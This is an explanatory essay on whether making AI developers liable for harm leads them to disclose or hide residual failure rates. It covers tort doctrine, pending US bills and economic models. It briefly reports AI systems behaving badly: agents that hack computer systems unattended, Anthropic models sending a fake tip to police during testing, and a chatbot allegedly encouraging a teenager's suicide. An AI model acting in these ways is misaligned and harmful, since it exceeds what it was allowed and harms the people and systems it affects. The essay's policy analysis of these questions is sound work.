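# How moving liability from users to AI developers changes what developers disclose about residual risk

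## Residual risk, disclosure and the move of liability to developers

When an AI system's failure causes a loss, the cost can fall on the victim, on the person or business that used the system, or on the company that built it. In the United States, developers have mostly tried to keep it with users through their contracts. Since 2025, members of both parties in Congress, some state legislators and senior officials in the Trump administration have argued that developers should bear more of it. Developers hold most of the information about how often their systems fail, because they run the tests, so a change in who pays may change what they publish. Some people expect a developer facing lawsuits to publish more about its systems' failures, while others expect it to publish less, to hide the facts in a long list of warnings, or to stop testing.

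### A tool that fails twice in a hundred uses

In a hypothetical case, a hospital buys software that flags fractures in wrist X-rays. Before release, the developer retrained the model and added a filter for blurred images, then tested the software on 5,000 scans that specialists had already read. It still got 100 wrong, or 2 in 100. An emergency doctor later relies on the software and sends a patient home with a broken wrist.

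ISO/IEC Guide 51, the safety guidance for writers of international standards, defines residual risk as "risk remaining after risk reduction measures have been implemented". ISO 14971, the risk management standard for medical devices, has almost the same wording. The figure of 2 in 100 is a known failure rate, which is how often a system fails at a stated task under stated conditions, as measured by its developer. It is not yet the residual risk, because "risk" in both documents combines the probability of harm with its severity.

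Calculating the risk from the failure rate also requires knowing how many errors doctors catch and how much harm the rest cause. Suppose the hospital reads 10,000 scans a year and the software makes about 200 errors. If doctors catch most of them and 10 patients suffer a lasting injury that costs $50,000 each, the residual risk is $500,000 a year, or $50 a scan. The stated conditions also matter because the failure rate can differ outside them. The software might fail on 6 in 100 children's wrists, and a developer that tested only adults would not know.

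Four audiences might want the number. The doctor needs it to decide when to check a scan herself. A regulator needs it to decide whether to allow the product on the market. A court usually sees it after an injury, through discovery, the stage of a lawsuit when each side must hand over relevant internal documents. The public (patients, journalists, rival companies, investors) sees whatever the developer posts. This is often a model card, which describes a model's intended uses, test results and limitations, or a system card, a similar but longer document that accompanies a major model and reports its safety tests. These audiences overlap, since doctors and plaintiffs' lawyers can also read a model card.

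With bad news of this kind a developer can do one of four things:

- State it with a number: "wrong on 2 of 100 adult wrist scans, in a test of 5,000". A doctor can act on that.
- Bury it. The manual lists forty hazards, "may produce inaccurate results" among them, and gives no sizes. Lawyers and psychologists call this over-warning, because readers can't tell which of the forty matter.
- Withhold it. The test report stays on the company's servers, where discovery can still reach it.
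- Never measure it, which leaves nothing to publish and nothing for discovery to reach.

A developer can also combine these, for instance by giving the regulator the number and telling the doctor about the forty hazards. The ISO 14971 standard requires medical device manufacturers to inform users of significant residual risks, but a company selling software that drafts contracts or screens job applicants has no reason to follow it.

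### Who pays for the two errors

Under negligence, the developer pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. American judges often explain reasonable care with a formula from Judge Learned Hand's opinion in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). A party is careless if it skips a precaution whose burden B is smaller than the probability of harm P times the size of the loss L:

B < P × L

In the hospital case, halving the error rate would prevent about $25 of harm per scan. If halving it costs $10 a scan, a developer that doesn't do so is negligent and pays damages. If it costs $40 a scan, a reasonable developer would leave the rate where it is, and the injured patient would bear the loss, or the doctor would if relying on the software was careless. Hawthorne raises this difficulty for AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, arguing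 that if reasonable care cannot eliminate the risk to third parties, companies and users have to consider whether negligence is an adequate framework.

Under pure strict liability, courts don't ask whether the developer took care. It pays the whole $500,000, whatever it spent on safety or printed in the manual. The developer would probably add about $50 to the price of each scan, so hospitals would still bear the cost, but as a steady charge instead of large losses from ten injuries. American courts apply this rule to a few unusually dangerous activities, such as blasting. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a group that campaigns for stricter control of AI, has drafted a model bill that would extend it to developers of the most powerful AI systems when those systems cause catastrophic harm. A missed wrist fracture would fall far below that threshold.

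A maker is liable for failure to warn if it doesn't tell users about a risk it knew of or should have known of, so disclosure largely determines who pays. A developer has a good defence if it gave the hospital the failure rate and described the scans on which the software does worst. A doctor who then relied on the software blindly is the more likely defendant. (For prescription drugs and many medical devices, most states let the maker meet its duty by warning the doctor instead of the patient.) If the developer withheld the failure rate, the plaintiff can use that as strong evidence against it, as happened with makers of asbestos and cars.

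The "should have known" standard also covers developers that never measured a risk, because a court can find that a competent company would have tested for it. But the plaintiff then has to reconstruct what the test would have shown, without the developer's data and probably without access to the model. This is much harder than producing a memo that shows the developer knew about the risk.

### Why "strict" product liability still needs a defect

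Product law's version of strict liability is narrower than the name suggests. For much of the nineteenth century, a person hurt by a product could generally sue the maker only if he had bought it directly from the maker. New York's highest court dropped that requirement for negligence claims in *MacPherson v. Buick* (1916), but the injured person still had to prove that the maker had been careless.

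The decisive step came in 1963, when the California Supreme Court decided *Greenman v. Yuba Power Products*. William Greenman was using a Shopsmith, a combined saw, drill and lathe that his wife had given him, when a piece of wood flew out and struck him on the forehead. The manufacturer argued that he had waited too long to give the notice required for a warranty claim. Justice Roger Traynor, writing for the court, held that the notice didn't matter because the manufacturer's liability did not rest on a contract. A manufacturer is strictly liable if it puts a product on the market, knowing that people will use it without inspecting it for defects, and a defect injures someone.

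Two years later the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and professors, put a similar rule into section 402A of its Restatement (Second) of Torts. Restatements summarize case law and bind nobody until a court adopts them, but most states adopted this one in some form. Under section 402A, the seller of a product in a "defective condition unreasonably dangerous" to the user is liable for the harm it causes, even if the seller took all possible care. The drafters kept the word "defective" because they did not want sellers to have to insure buyers against every harm, including cuts from ordinary knives and drunkenness from good whiskey.

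The American Law Institute's 1998 Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability divides defects into three kinds, and an unavoidable error rate is hard to classify as any of them.

A *manufacturing defect* is a departure from the product's intended design, such as a hairline crack in a soda bottle. The bottler is liable even if it took care and only one bottle in ten thousand is defective. A plaintiff might compare the missed fracture to that bottle, since 98 readings were fine and this one wasn't. The developer would answer that every copy of the software is identical and that this copy ran exactly as designed. The comparison has some merit, and the two accidents look much the same to the patient, but the developer probably has the stronger argument under the wording of the Restatement.

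A *design defect* exists when a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk and its omission left the product not reasonably safe. If no available system fails less often than 2 in 100 uses at a sensible cost, the plaintiff has no such alternative to point to. If a competitor was already selling one that failed once in 100 uses, a system that failed twice might count as defective. The failure rate alone therefore doesn't determine whether a design is defective, and the inquiry ends up close to Hand's formula.

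A *warning defect* is a missing or inadequate warning about a foreseeable risk, which is failure to warn again, with reasonableness built into it.

Some states still use an older test, under which a product is defective if it is more dangerous than an ordinary user would expect. A doctor who has read "2 in 100" on the label expects that rate, so an honest label lowers the developer's exposure to liability. The commentary to section 402A also makes an exception for products that people badly need but that cannot be made safe. Its example is the rabies vaccine of the time, which could injure patients but which they took because the disease was fatal. The exception applies only if the maker prepares the product properly and gives a proper warning. Courts have used it mainly for drugs and medical devices, but it fits the scan-reading software better than anything else in the old law.

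In the hospital's case, a developer that took care and published its failure rate may well pay nothing for the two errors, even though the rule is called strict liability. Product liability in tort also covers only certain losses. It applies to injury and damage to other property, but in most states not to purely financial loss. If the software prepares tax returns and its two errors cost a business money, the business generally has to rely on its contract.

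### How responsibility is moving now

The developer usually drafts that contract. Software companies commonly sell their products "as is", cap the damages they will pay, and make customers responsible for checking the results. According to the Future of Life Institute (2026), AI developers routinely use contracts with businesses to push responsibility onto smaller firms that have little ability to test or fix the underlying model. The Institute makes this claim to support its own model legislation and does not present it as a survey finding, but it fits ordinary practice in the software trade. These contracts give developers only limited protection, because they don't bind people who never agreed to them, such as the patient with the broken wrist.

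Whether that patient can use product law depends partly on whether AI software is a "product", and American courts have not settled this. The UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product* points to *Garcia v. Character.AI*, in which the court let a product liability claim against a chatbot developer proceed. As of December 2025, no court had decided liability in the chatbot cases (Drug and Device Law Blog, 2025). The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, which applies to products that reach the market after December 9, 2026, counts software as a product.

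#### The AI LEAD Act: a bill

Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025. It would classify AI systems as products and let individuals, state attorneys general and the US Attorney General sue over them in federal court. Hawley compared the bill to the law that lets parents sue the maker of a defective toy car (Office of Senator Josh Hawley, *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*, 2025). The comparison takes the defect for granted, but a defect is hard to establish in software with a steady error rate.

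The bill would let plaintiffs sue on four grounds: negligent design, negligent failure to warn, breach of an express warranty, and strict liability for a defective and unreasonably dangerous condition. The Drug and Device Law Blog notes that the bill has no separate claim for manufacturing defects. This matters for the two errors because the cracked-bottle argument belongs under that claim, and a plaintiff would have to make it under strict liability instead.

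Two details of the design claim are relevant to published failure rates. Leake Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers*, a law firm's analysis, explains that a plaintiff could win without a reasonable alternative design by showing that the design was "manifestly unreasonable", which the bill does not expressly define. A court could also infer a defect, without proof of a specific one, if that kind of accident ordinarily results from a defect and other causes did not wholly explain it. A developer with a published failure rate of 2 in 100 could reply that such errors ordinarily occur without a defect, an argument that would be harder to make for a developer that had published nothing. The firm finds the bill close to existing law on warnings, since developers would be judged by what a reasonably prudent person would have told users about foreseeable risks.

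The doctor and the hospital would mostly drop out of the case. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's section-by-section guide, the bill defines a "deployer" as anyone who uses or operates the system, which includes both of them. Deployers would be liable only if they substantially modified the system or intentionally misused it, according to the sponsors' one-page summary, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act*. Even then, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025), a deployer could ask the court to dismiss it from the suit if the developer is available and solvent. This proposal moves the loss from user to developer more directly than any of the others.

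Others have copied the pattern. An Illinois bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Design Requirements Act*, has nearly the same division between developers and deployers. Senator Marsha Blackburn's discussion draft, described in Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability*, would combine negligence, strict liability and warranty claims against developers with federal preemption of state AI rules. Two other bills, the federal RISE Act and Illinois SB 3444, would instead protect developers from certain suits if they publish specified documents.

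#### The Hawley-Murphy bill and the CLAIM Act draft

In the autumn of 2026, attention turned from chatbots to agents that break into computer systems. On October 1, Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy, a Democrat, announced the AI Agent Accountability Act, which would impose civil and criminal penalties on developers whose agents commit hacking (LaCasse, *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability*). *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the trigger for these penalties as a failure to put reasonable limits on a model's hacking skills. That is a negligence standard or close to one, so a developer that set reasonable limits would escape the penalties even if its model had a residual failure rate.

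Accounts of the bill's status conflict. Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*, describes the senators as introducing it. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026) calls it upcoming, and LaCasse wrote that they planned to introduce it. The senators' press release, carried by Targeted News Service, uses the word "announced". It is safest to describe the bill as announced.

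Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the CLAIM Act on October 7. Wu (2026) reports in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* that it would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers. Stanciuc reports that developers would be responsible for harm even if they took reasonable care, which makes the draft much tougher than the Hawley-Murphy bill. A week earlier, Georgetown law professor Paul Ohm had made a similar suggestion to Hawley's subcommittee, but only for serious physical injury or death linked to an AI-related cyber incident. Ohm would have applied it to businesses using AI agents as well as to developers.

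#### The White House: a preference for lawsuits

Trump's officials also want to hold developers liable without new statutes, a policy position that does not change anyone's legal duties. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September 2026 that safety is best guaranteed when "the creators are liable for what they build and generate". *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reports that David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead official on AI, argues that existing liability law would work better than new rules.

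Existing law may not do what Bessent describes. Ben Hayum, a researcher at the Center for a New American Security, told Eastland that it is unsettled whether AI companies must secure their models against contributing to harm, or whether users share responsibility for what they instruct the models to do. The main federal hacking statute requires proof of intent, which is hard to attribute to an agent acting alone. Stanciuc reports that Gabriel Weil, who teaches law at the University of Houston, said that when an agent commits some acts for which a person could be prosecuted, "no one could be liable under current law".

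The administration also demands disclosure. On October 9 its new Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force on AI, told companies to disclose incidents involving their models immediately and repair any harm, and it threatened unspecified consequences for delay. Stanciuc writes that the task force was responding to Anthropic's disclosure that its models had sent a fake tip to police during testing. The demand covers incidents, meaning single events that have already happened. The scan-reading software might never produce an incident if its failures go unnoticed, even if it keeps failing at the rate of 2 in 100 seen in testing.

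#### Democrats' plans for the next Congress

If the present Congress does not pass the AI LEAD Act before its term ends on January 3, 2027, the bill will lapse and its sponsors would have to introduce it again. Democrats will then control both houses. They plan bills to require independent testing of advanced AI systems and to clarify when AI companies are liable for harm, and Trahan intends to pursue both, according to Claims Journal's *Democrats Planning Flood of AI Bills When They Take Control of Congress* (2026). The bills are unlikely to become law while Trump can veto them, because an override takes two-thirds of each chamber, but Democrats could also attach AI provisions to routine bills that Congress has to pass every year.

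Control of House committees may affect disclosure sooner than any liability statute could. In October, Representative Zoe Lofgren and other senior House Democrats asked OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google and SpaceX to describe their security practices and report cases in which their AI tools acted in ways their designers did not intend. Democrats were then in the minority and could not require the companies to answer, but from January they can compel executives to testify.

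## The view that liability makes developers candid

People who expect liability to make developers candid argue that disclosure can save the developer money. Suppose the law makes the developer of the fracture software pay the $500,000 a year for the hospital's ten lasting injuries. Better software would prevent some of these injuries, and better-informed doctors would prevent others. A doctor who learns that the software misreads 6 in 100 children's wrists will probably check those scans herself. If that prevents four of the ten injuries, telling her saves the developer $200,000.

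Telling her also loses the developer some sales, since some hospitals will buy a rival's product once they see the figure. A liable developer still comes out ahead if the damages it avoids exceed the profit it loses. The economists Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell have modelled this comparison formally. When the hospital bears the loss, the hospital keeps the $200,000 that disclosure saves, and the developer mostly loses sales. Moving the loss to the developer should lead some firms to disclose risks they otherwise would not.

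Disclosure helps only if users act on what they learn. A hospital that no longer pays for missed fractures saves no money by having doctors reread children's scans, though doctors have professional reasons to do it anyway. A shop that uses an AI agent to process refunds may not check them if the developer covers its losses.

Liability also makes developers candid only if they actually pay. Under negligence, a careful developer owes nothing for the errors that remain, and scholars disagree about how often that would happen. Weil expects it to be common. He argues in *Your AI Breaks It?* that a developer that ran the standard tests before release would probably escape liability for a later scam, even if its engineers knew the safeguards were unlikely to hold. Similarly, in driving cases, courts ask whether the driver was speeding or drunk, not whether the trip was worth the risk. Yale's Ketan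 Ramakrishnan replies in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* that releasing a model despite a substantial residual risk can itself be careless. He found no AI developer that had defended a suit by calling its model's dangerous behaviour impossible to predict or prevent. They all said they had taken reasonable precautions.

### Silence as a separate wrong

Failure-to-warn claims fill part of this gap, because a developer that took every sensible precaution in its design can still lose if it did not disclose the 6 in 100. Normally the plaintiff would also have to prove that the doctor would have followed a warning, which is hard when nobody gave one. Ramakrishnan notes that courts have eased this burden with a "heeding presumption", which lets a case reach the jury on fairly weak evidence.

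The duty also grows with the danger. In *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), a case about a diet drug, Pennsylvania's highest court described a continuum from a warning, through a stronger warning, to taking the product off the market. All this gives a developer a reason to disclose something about risk, but whether it gives a figure such as "6 in 100" or adds a forty-first hazard to the list in its manual depends on what courts accept as adequate.

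Withholding the test report is even riskier because discovery in a lawsuit could expose it. Suppose that withholding the report preserves $300,000 of profit, but that its release in a lawsuit would cost the company $1.5 million in extra damages and lost customers. Withholding it then pays only if the chance of exposure is below 1 in 5. Ramakrishnan accepts that negligence suits have an advantage here, because a plaintiff who must prove carelessness has to examine the company's internal deliberations, while under strict liability she can win without them. He cites research in which private litigators helped to start car recalls, and studies that found the threat to a company's reputation a better deterrent than the damages.

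The chance of exposure may still be low. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) points out that most viable claims settle before judgment, and the rest can take years or even decades. If a thief uses an AI system to steal someone's bank password, the victim may never find out that AI was involved.

Both sides in the chatbot suits have used a developer's testing record. The estate of Adam Raine, a teenager who killed himself, alleges that an OpenAI chatbot encouraged him. According to its complaint, the company squeezed months of safety evaluation into a week to launch GPT-4o a day ahead of Google's Gemini. OpenAI answered that it had tested the model thoroughly, including on users' mental health, and pointed to its published safety scorecard. Publication therefore gave OpenAI something to cite, but the model had passed the test it cited. A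 published failure rate would help a developer much less, except against a claim that it had failed to warn.

### What an insurer needs to know

A developer that faces claims it can't predict will want insurance, and an insurer wants failure data before it sets a price. For the hospital's scans, an insurer that knew the developer's figures could start from the expected $500,000 a year and add its own costs and profit. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) observes that insurers charge extra for uncertainty, so an insurer that had to guess would probably ask for more. A developer with good test results would therefore save money by sharing them with the insurer.

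Weil and Arnold (2025) argue in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier* that none of this happens without liability. The Institute for Law & AI published their comments, but the views are Weil and Arnold's own. In their view, companies that don't expect to pay for harm have no reason to insure against it. Requiring insurance wouldn't solve the problem, because premiums stop tracking risk if the law rarely makes the companies pay.

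Trout uses nuclear power as the model for accidents too rare to leave useful statistics. Insurers of American nuclear plants can't set premiums from past claims alone, so they model how a reactor could fail and send specialist engineers to inspect it. One nuclear insurance mutual also requires its members to join the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, the industry's self-regulatory body. When one utility didn't act on the institute's warnings, the institute took them to the utility's board and the federal regulator, and the utility's two top executives lost their jobs.

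Insurers don't normally share their findings widely, and an AI insurer would have little reason to. It would learn the failure rate but would have no general duty to tell doctors, and the developer might insist on confidentiality. A buyer could easily see the premium, but not necessarily the failure rate.

### A premium in place of a warning label

In 2017, Mark Geistfeld, a law professor at New York University, proposed that makers of self-driving cars could warn buyers about crash risk by disclosing the annual premium for insuring the car. One operating system drives a whole fleet, so the fleet's crashes are in effect the record of a single driver, and a court can judge the system on that record without analyzing each accident. A maker would meet its duty of reasonably safe design if testing before sale showed that the fleet drove at least twice as safely as conventional cars. Disclosing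 the premium would meet its duty to warn buyers about the remaining risk. Geistfeld wanted federal regulations on both duties so that makers would not face different rules in different states.

If a fleet of 100,000 cars has 500 crashes a year at an average cost of $80,000, the losses come to $40 million, or $400 a car, and an insurer would charge somewhat more than that. For a car that crashed three times as often, the premium would start at $1,200, though the label "may crash in some conditions" would be equally true of both cars. A maker has much less control over the premium than over the wording of its label, because an insurer that set the premium too low would lose its own money. A maker that never measured the risk would have no reliable figure to give and would still be exposed to lawsuits.

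Once the carmaker had met both duties, it would owe nothing for crashes of a fully working system, although it would still pay for faulty hardware and programming errors. Insurance on the car would cover the rest. Geistfeld's carmaker therefore discloses to avoid liability, unlike the developer in the hospital example, which discloses because it is paying for the injuries.

A buyer can learn from a premium how large the risk is, but not when to take care, so the maker would still have to explain that the system struggles in heavy snow. Geistfeld's warnings would cover such limits too. A single premium also suits a product that does one job. A general-purpose model that drafts contracts, writes code and answers medical questions fails at a different rate in each task, and one premium would average those rates into a figure that no user could apply to a particular task.

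### Arguments about disclosure and arguments about care

Geistfeld would change the rules to reward disclosure, but Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) think existing law already rewards it. Among writers on AI, they make the most direct argument about openness, claiming in *Catastrophic Liability* that "transparency reduces liability exposure for responsible developers". A company can be negligent even if it follows standard practice in its industry. In 1932, a court faulted a tugboat for having no working radio receiver, although tugs commonly went without one. By the same reasoning, a voluntary standard such as the AI risk management framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology can already count in court. A developer that has documented its compliance has evidence of care if someone sues.

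Their most relevant evidence comes from nuclear power, where Decker and Rauhut studied incentives for security. After consulting judges, lawyers and insurers, they concluded that thorough records of governance can reduce an operator's liability and make insurance easier to get. This conclusion rests on professional opinion rather than lawsuit outcomes, and it concerns records of how a company manages risk. A developer could keep excellent records of this kind and show them to its insurer without ever publishing a failure rate. The argument also depends heavily on what counts as "responsible". Kierans and colleagues expect courts to consider practices revealed by subpoena, which would presumably include a decision to leave a known fault unfixed.

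Most of the other writers who favour liability argue that it would make developers more careful. Weil wants strict liability because developers know more than any regulator about the weaknesses of their systems, and would use that knowledge if they had to pay for the harm. But a developer can fix a fault without disclosing it. Van der Merwe and colleagues also argue that developers will take more precautions if they might have to pay damages. Weil and Arnold say transparency makes liability work better, because a developer and its customers can divide the risk sensibly by contract if both know how large it is, but they don't claim that liability will produce that transparency.

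Ramakrishnan defends negligence as the main basis for suing AI developers, partly because it lets courts weigh a model's public benefits against its dangers. But he disputes the view that liability makes developers candid. He grants that a developer can offer its investigations as proof of care, but the same records may help a plaintiff prove that the model caused the harm and that the company knew of the risk, which can bring punitive damages. He doubts that strict liability would solve this problem. A developer might even release a model's weights, the numbers that let anyone run it, partly because victims would find misuse harder to trace than if the model ran on the developer's own logged servers. That choice could count against the developer as careless under negligence, but not under strict liability.

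### Bystanders

A warning to the user does not inform bystanders. A pedestrian hit by a self-driving car never saw the premium, and a company whose network an AI agent breaks into has probably never read the model's system card. Weil and Arnold consider the case for liability particularly strong for bystanders, because bystanders have no contract with the developer in which to bargain over the risk. Geistfeld would let them sue for ordinary negligence if a manufacturer's design did not treat their safety as equal to that of its customers.

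Both answers give the developer a reason to prevent the harm, but not necessarily a reason to disclose the risk. Warning users protects other people only where a user can step in, as the doctor can for her patient or a driver can by switching the system off in snow. If an agent works unattended, the developer would do better to spend its money on fixing the fault. The argument that liability makes developers candid is therefore weakest for the rogue agents that Congress has recently been concerned with.

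### Developers that cannot pay

A developer can't lose more than it owns. Ramakrishnan imagines a developer with $5 billion in assets and a model that might cause a $200 billion catastrophe. The developer can choose among three levels of safety spending. The last two columns are calculated from his figures.

| Safety regime | Cost | Chance of catastrophe | Developer's expected loss | Expected harm to society |
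|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $50 million | $2 billion |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $25 million | $1 billion |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $5 million | $200 million |

Society does best with the comprehensive regime, but under strict liability the developer buys the basic one, because its total bill is $60 million with the basic regime, $75 million with the advanced and $205 million with the comprehensive. Ramakrishnan argues that negligence does better because a developer that takes care may escape paying. On these figures it does only somewhat better. If a court accepted the advanced regime as reasonable care, the developer would spend $50 million on that regime rather than face the $60 million bill that comes with the basic one. It would still not buy the comprehensive regime, even if that was the only way to escape liability.

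The same ceiling weakens the developer's reason to disclose. If publishing a known flaw let users halve the risk from 1% to 0.5%, society would avoid $1 billion of expected harm, but the developer would reduce its expected liability by only $25 million. It would keep quiet if it expected disclosure to reduce its sales by more than that.

Trout would deal with this through compulsory insurance, with a cap on liability set well above what developers could pay themselves, so that they bear more of the risk through their premiums. Weil would have courts award punitive damages for near misses, smaller harms that could easily have become catastrophes. He calculates that with 1,000 near misses for every catastrophe, such awards could cover harms up to 1,000 times the largest insurable loss, but with only 10 they would probably not deter the worst risks. Under this rule, a developer would owe the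 most for the incidents that best reveal what its systems might do, which gives it a strong reason not to disclose them.

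## The view that liability makes developers conceal

Any liable developer faces a version of the near-miss problem, because its own test records can become evidence against it. Suppose an engineer at the fracture-software company sorts the test scans by age and finds that the software misreads 6 in 100 scans of children's wrists. She emails her manager and suggests limiting the release to adults, but the manager releases the software for everyone.

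A year later the software misses a fracture in a nine-year-old, and her family sues. Their lawyers request every document about the software's accuracy, and the developer has to hand over the email. The email proves that the developer knew, so the family no longer needs to argue about what a competent company would have discovered. If the developer warned only of "inaccurate results" in the manual, the lawyers can show the jury the manual and the email side by side. The family can also use the email to seek punitive damages, which most states reserve for malice, fraud or conscious disregard of a danger.

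Juries do see documents of this kind. *The Next Step In Creating a Culture of Risk Avoidance* (Maskin, 2012), a seminar paper by a lawyer who defends companies in product cases, describes *Bowden v. Spalding & Evenflo*, a Florida case in which the plaintiffs used documents showing that Sears engineers had recommended changes to the design of a baby exerciser. The jury awarded $7.54 million. One email can also do damage in many lawsuits at once. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that eight state attorneys general announced separate suits against OpenAI on October 14, 2026, with the same outside lawyers and long identical passages.

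### Not measuring, or not writing it down

The company could have avoided the email by never sorting the scans by age. It might simply never fund testing on children, without anyone forbidding it. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) makes this argument about AI, claiming that without documentation requirements, developers in safety-critical fields have a "perverse incentive" to suppress records of danger. Its evidence is published legal advice and a lawsuit that Ford lost, so it shows what lawyers recommend but not what AI developers do. It proposes compulsory documentation rather than less liability.

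A developer has to do some testing, since it needs measurements to improve the software and hospitals will ask for some. It is most likely to skip extra tests that might reveal problems, such as a breakdown of results by age or a long trial of an agent working unattended.

If the engineer does run the test, she can still avoid writing down the result. FindLaw's *Safe Communication*, which the AI paper quotes, gives a very similar example in which an engineer emails a supervisor about a design problem, and the email later shows that the company had notice of it. FindLaw recommends phone calls and meetings instead. She can also record the result in vague terms. ASIS International (2023), an association of security managers, suggests writing something "specifically vague", although its example is a harassment complaint, not a product test. In that style, she could replace "6 in 100 wrong, we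 shouldn't release this for children" with "performance on younger patients is an area for further work". The second version would tell a jury or the next engineer little about the risk.

Maskin's guidelines warn employees against discussing product safety in cost-benefit terms. It is odd that this advice is needed, because Hand's formula makes reasonable care depend on comparing the cost of a precaution with the harm. A company that never writes this comparison down has no record of having made it.

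Maskin denies recommending a cover-up, and much of his paper supports him. He warns that missing records can look like wrongdoing, and that a company that writes less also loses documents that would have shown it took care. He wants engineers to record tests fully and factually, and supervisors to "close the loop" with a second document showing what the company did about the problem. That works well for a fault the company has fixed, but a residual failure rate may have no affordable fix. The developer can then close the loop only by warning hospitals and accepting the lost sales.

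### Sending the test through the lawyers

Two rules let a company withhold documents in discovery. Attorney-client privilege covers confidential communications made to obtain legal advice. Work-product protection covers material that a party or its lawyers prepare because they expect a lawsuit. An opponent who shows a substantial need can sometimes get the facts in that material, but almost never the lawyers' opinions.

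Neither rule protects the underlying facts from disclosure. The US Supreme Court held in *Upjohn v. United States* (1981) that a company may withhold what its employees told its lawyers, but employees must still answer questions about what happened. If the engineer asks the company's lawyer whether the 6 in 100 requires a warning, her email is probably privileged, but her spreadsheet of results is not. Copying a lawyer on the email to her manager would not make it privileged, as Mintz Levin's *Tips for Electronic Communications* (2013), a law firm's guide for clients, points out.

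The developer could go further and have its lawyers commission the test, then claim privilege over the results. This might work for an investigation after an accident, but a court would probably treat a test that the company runs before every release as ordinary engineering. A party that reveals the helpful part of a privileged communication to gain an advantage in court can also lose protection for the rest, so a developer would struggle to keep its tests secret and still cite them as proof of care. OpenAI could point to its safety scorecard in the Raine case because it had published the scorecard.

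Litigation against Meta over teenagers' use of social media shows how far lawyers may go in shaping research. The D.C. Superior Court's *Order Granting the District's Opposed Motion for an Order Finding No Privilege*, from October 2025, describes four internal documents. In two, researchers passed on legal advice to remove findings about teenagers' vulnerability because government investigators might use them. A third concerned lawyers' efforts to block or redesign research on harm to teenagers' mental health. Judge Yvonne Williams ordered Meta to hand over all four under the crime-fraud exception, which removes privilege from advice that furthers a crime, a fraud or similar misconduct. She found only probable cause and did not decide whether Meta had done wrong. Meta called the exchanges "routine, appropriate lawyer-client discussions", according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Loses Bid to Block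 Internal Docs on Teen Mental Health*.

Other judges have been more protective of privilege. In January 2026, a federal judge in California found that the crime-fraud exception did not apply to certain Meta documents about its research on young users (Field, *No Crime-Fraud Exception For Meta Docs In Discovery Row*, 2026). In May, Magistrate Judge Peter Kang held that messages with in-house lawyers who urged changes to a slide deck were privileged, but he ordered Meta to produce the original deck (Daily Journal, *Judge rejects bid to pierce Meta privilege claims in social media MDL*, 2026). In July, the D.C. Court of Appeals let Judge Williams's ruling stand because it saw no "clear and indisputable error", according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), a business group that had asked for a reversal. That test is hard to meet, so the decision doesn't mean the appeals judges agreed with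 her.

Judge Kang's order suggests that privilege is a poor way to hide a finished result, since the plaintiffs can still get the first version of it. When a lawyer talks an engineer out of running a test, privilege hides that conversation much better, and there is no result for plaintiffs to get.

### Settling the first claims in secret

Even if the nine-year-old's family already has the email, the developer can pay them to keep quiet about it. Confidential settlements are common in product cases. In an investigation of Goodyear tires, the US road safety regulator noted that sealed court records and confidential settlements had kept claimants from sending it their data (Esquire Solutions' *Why secrecy matters in product liability*). The Heritage Foundation's *'Sunshine' Should Not Trump Privacy in Civil Litigation* (2009) defends the practice on the grounds that a secret settlement is a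 private contract like nearly any other.

*Secrecy and Safety* (Daughety and Reinganum, 2005) presents an economic model of how secret settlements affect later buyers. A firm sells to a first group of customers without knowing how safe its production technology is. Some are hurt and complain, and because only the firm hears all the complaints, only it learns the true harm rate. It can then keep the technology for a second group of customers or pay for a replacement of unknown quality. The second group also knows the harm rate if settlements are open, but has to guess it from the price if they are secret.

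The firm is strictly liable throughout, but an injured customer still needs convincing evidence that the product caused the injury. Daughety and Reinganum assume that fewer customers have such evidence when settlements are secret, because plaintiffs who can't talk to each other can't pool what they know. The firm keeps its technology if

h ≤ m + c / L

where h is the technology's harm rate, m is the average harm rate of a replacement, c is the cost of replacement per customer, and L is the total cost of an injury, including what both sides spend on settling.

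Suppose that m is 2 in 100, c is $715, each injury does $50,000 of harm, and each settlement costs the two sides a combined $25,000 to negotiate. If 60% of injured customers can prove their case under open settlements, L is $65,000 and the firm replaces any technology that injures more than 3.1 customers in 100. If secrecy cuts that share to 20%, L falls to $55,000 and the firm replaces only technology that injures more than 3.3 in 100. The firm would therefore replace a technology that injures 3.2 in 100 under open settlements but keep using it under secrecy.

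The gap is small because buyers in this version of the model know the firm is secretive, infer its product's safety from the price, and pay less for a dangerous product. They are also wary of high prices, so the safest products lose sales and the average safety of what people buy falls, even if secrecy doesn't weaken anyone's lawsuit. In a second version, where the price can't reveal safety, the firm keeps still more dangerous technology. That version is probably closer to a hospital buying software, since the hospital could hardly tell from the price whether the error rate is 2 or 6 in 100.

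Daughety and Reinganum also consider a law that moves losses from buyers to the firm without changing total losses. In the version of their model where prices reveal safety, this makes secrecy more attractive, because buyers who expect compensation worry less about hidden dangers and a secretive firm therefore loses fewer sales. Optimists about liability predict nearly the opposite.

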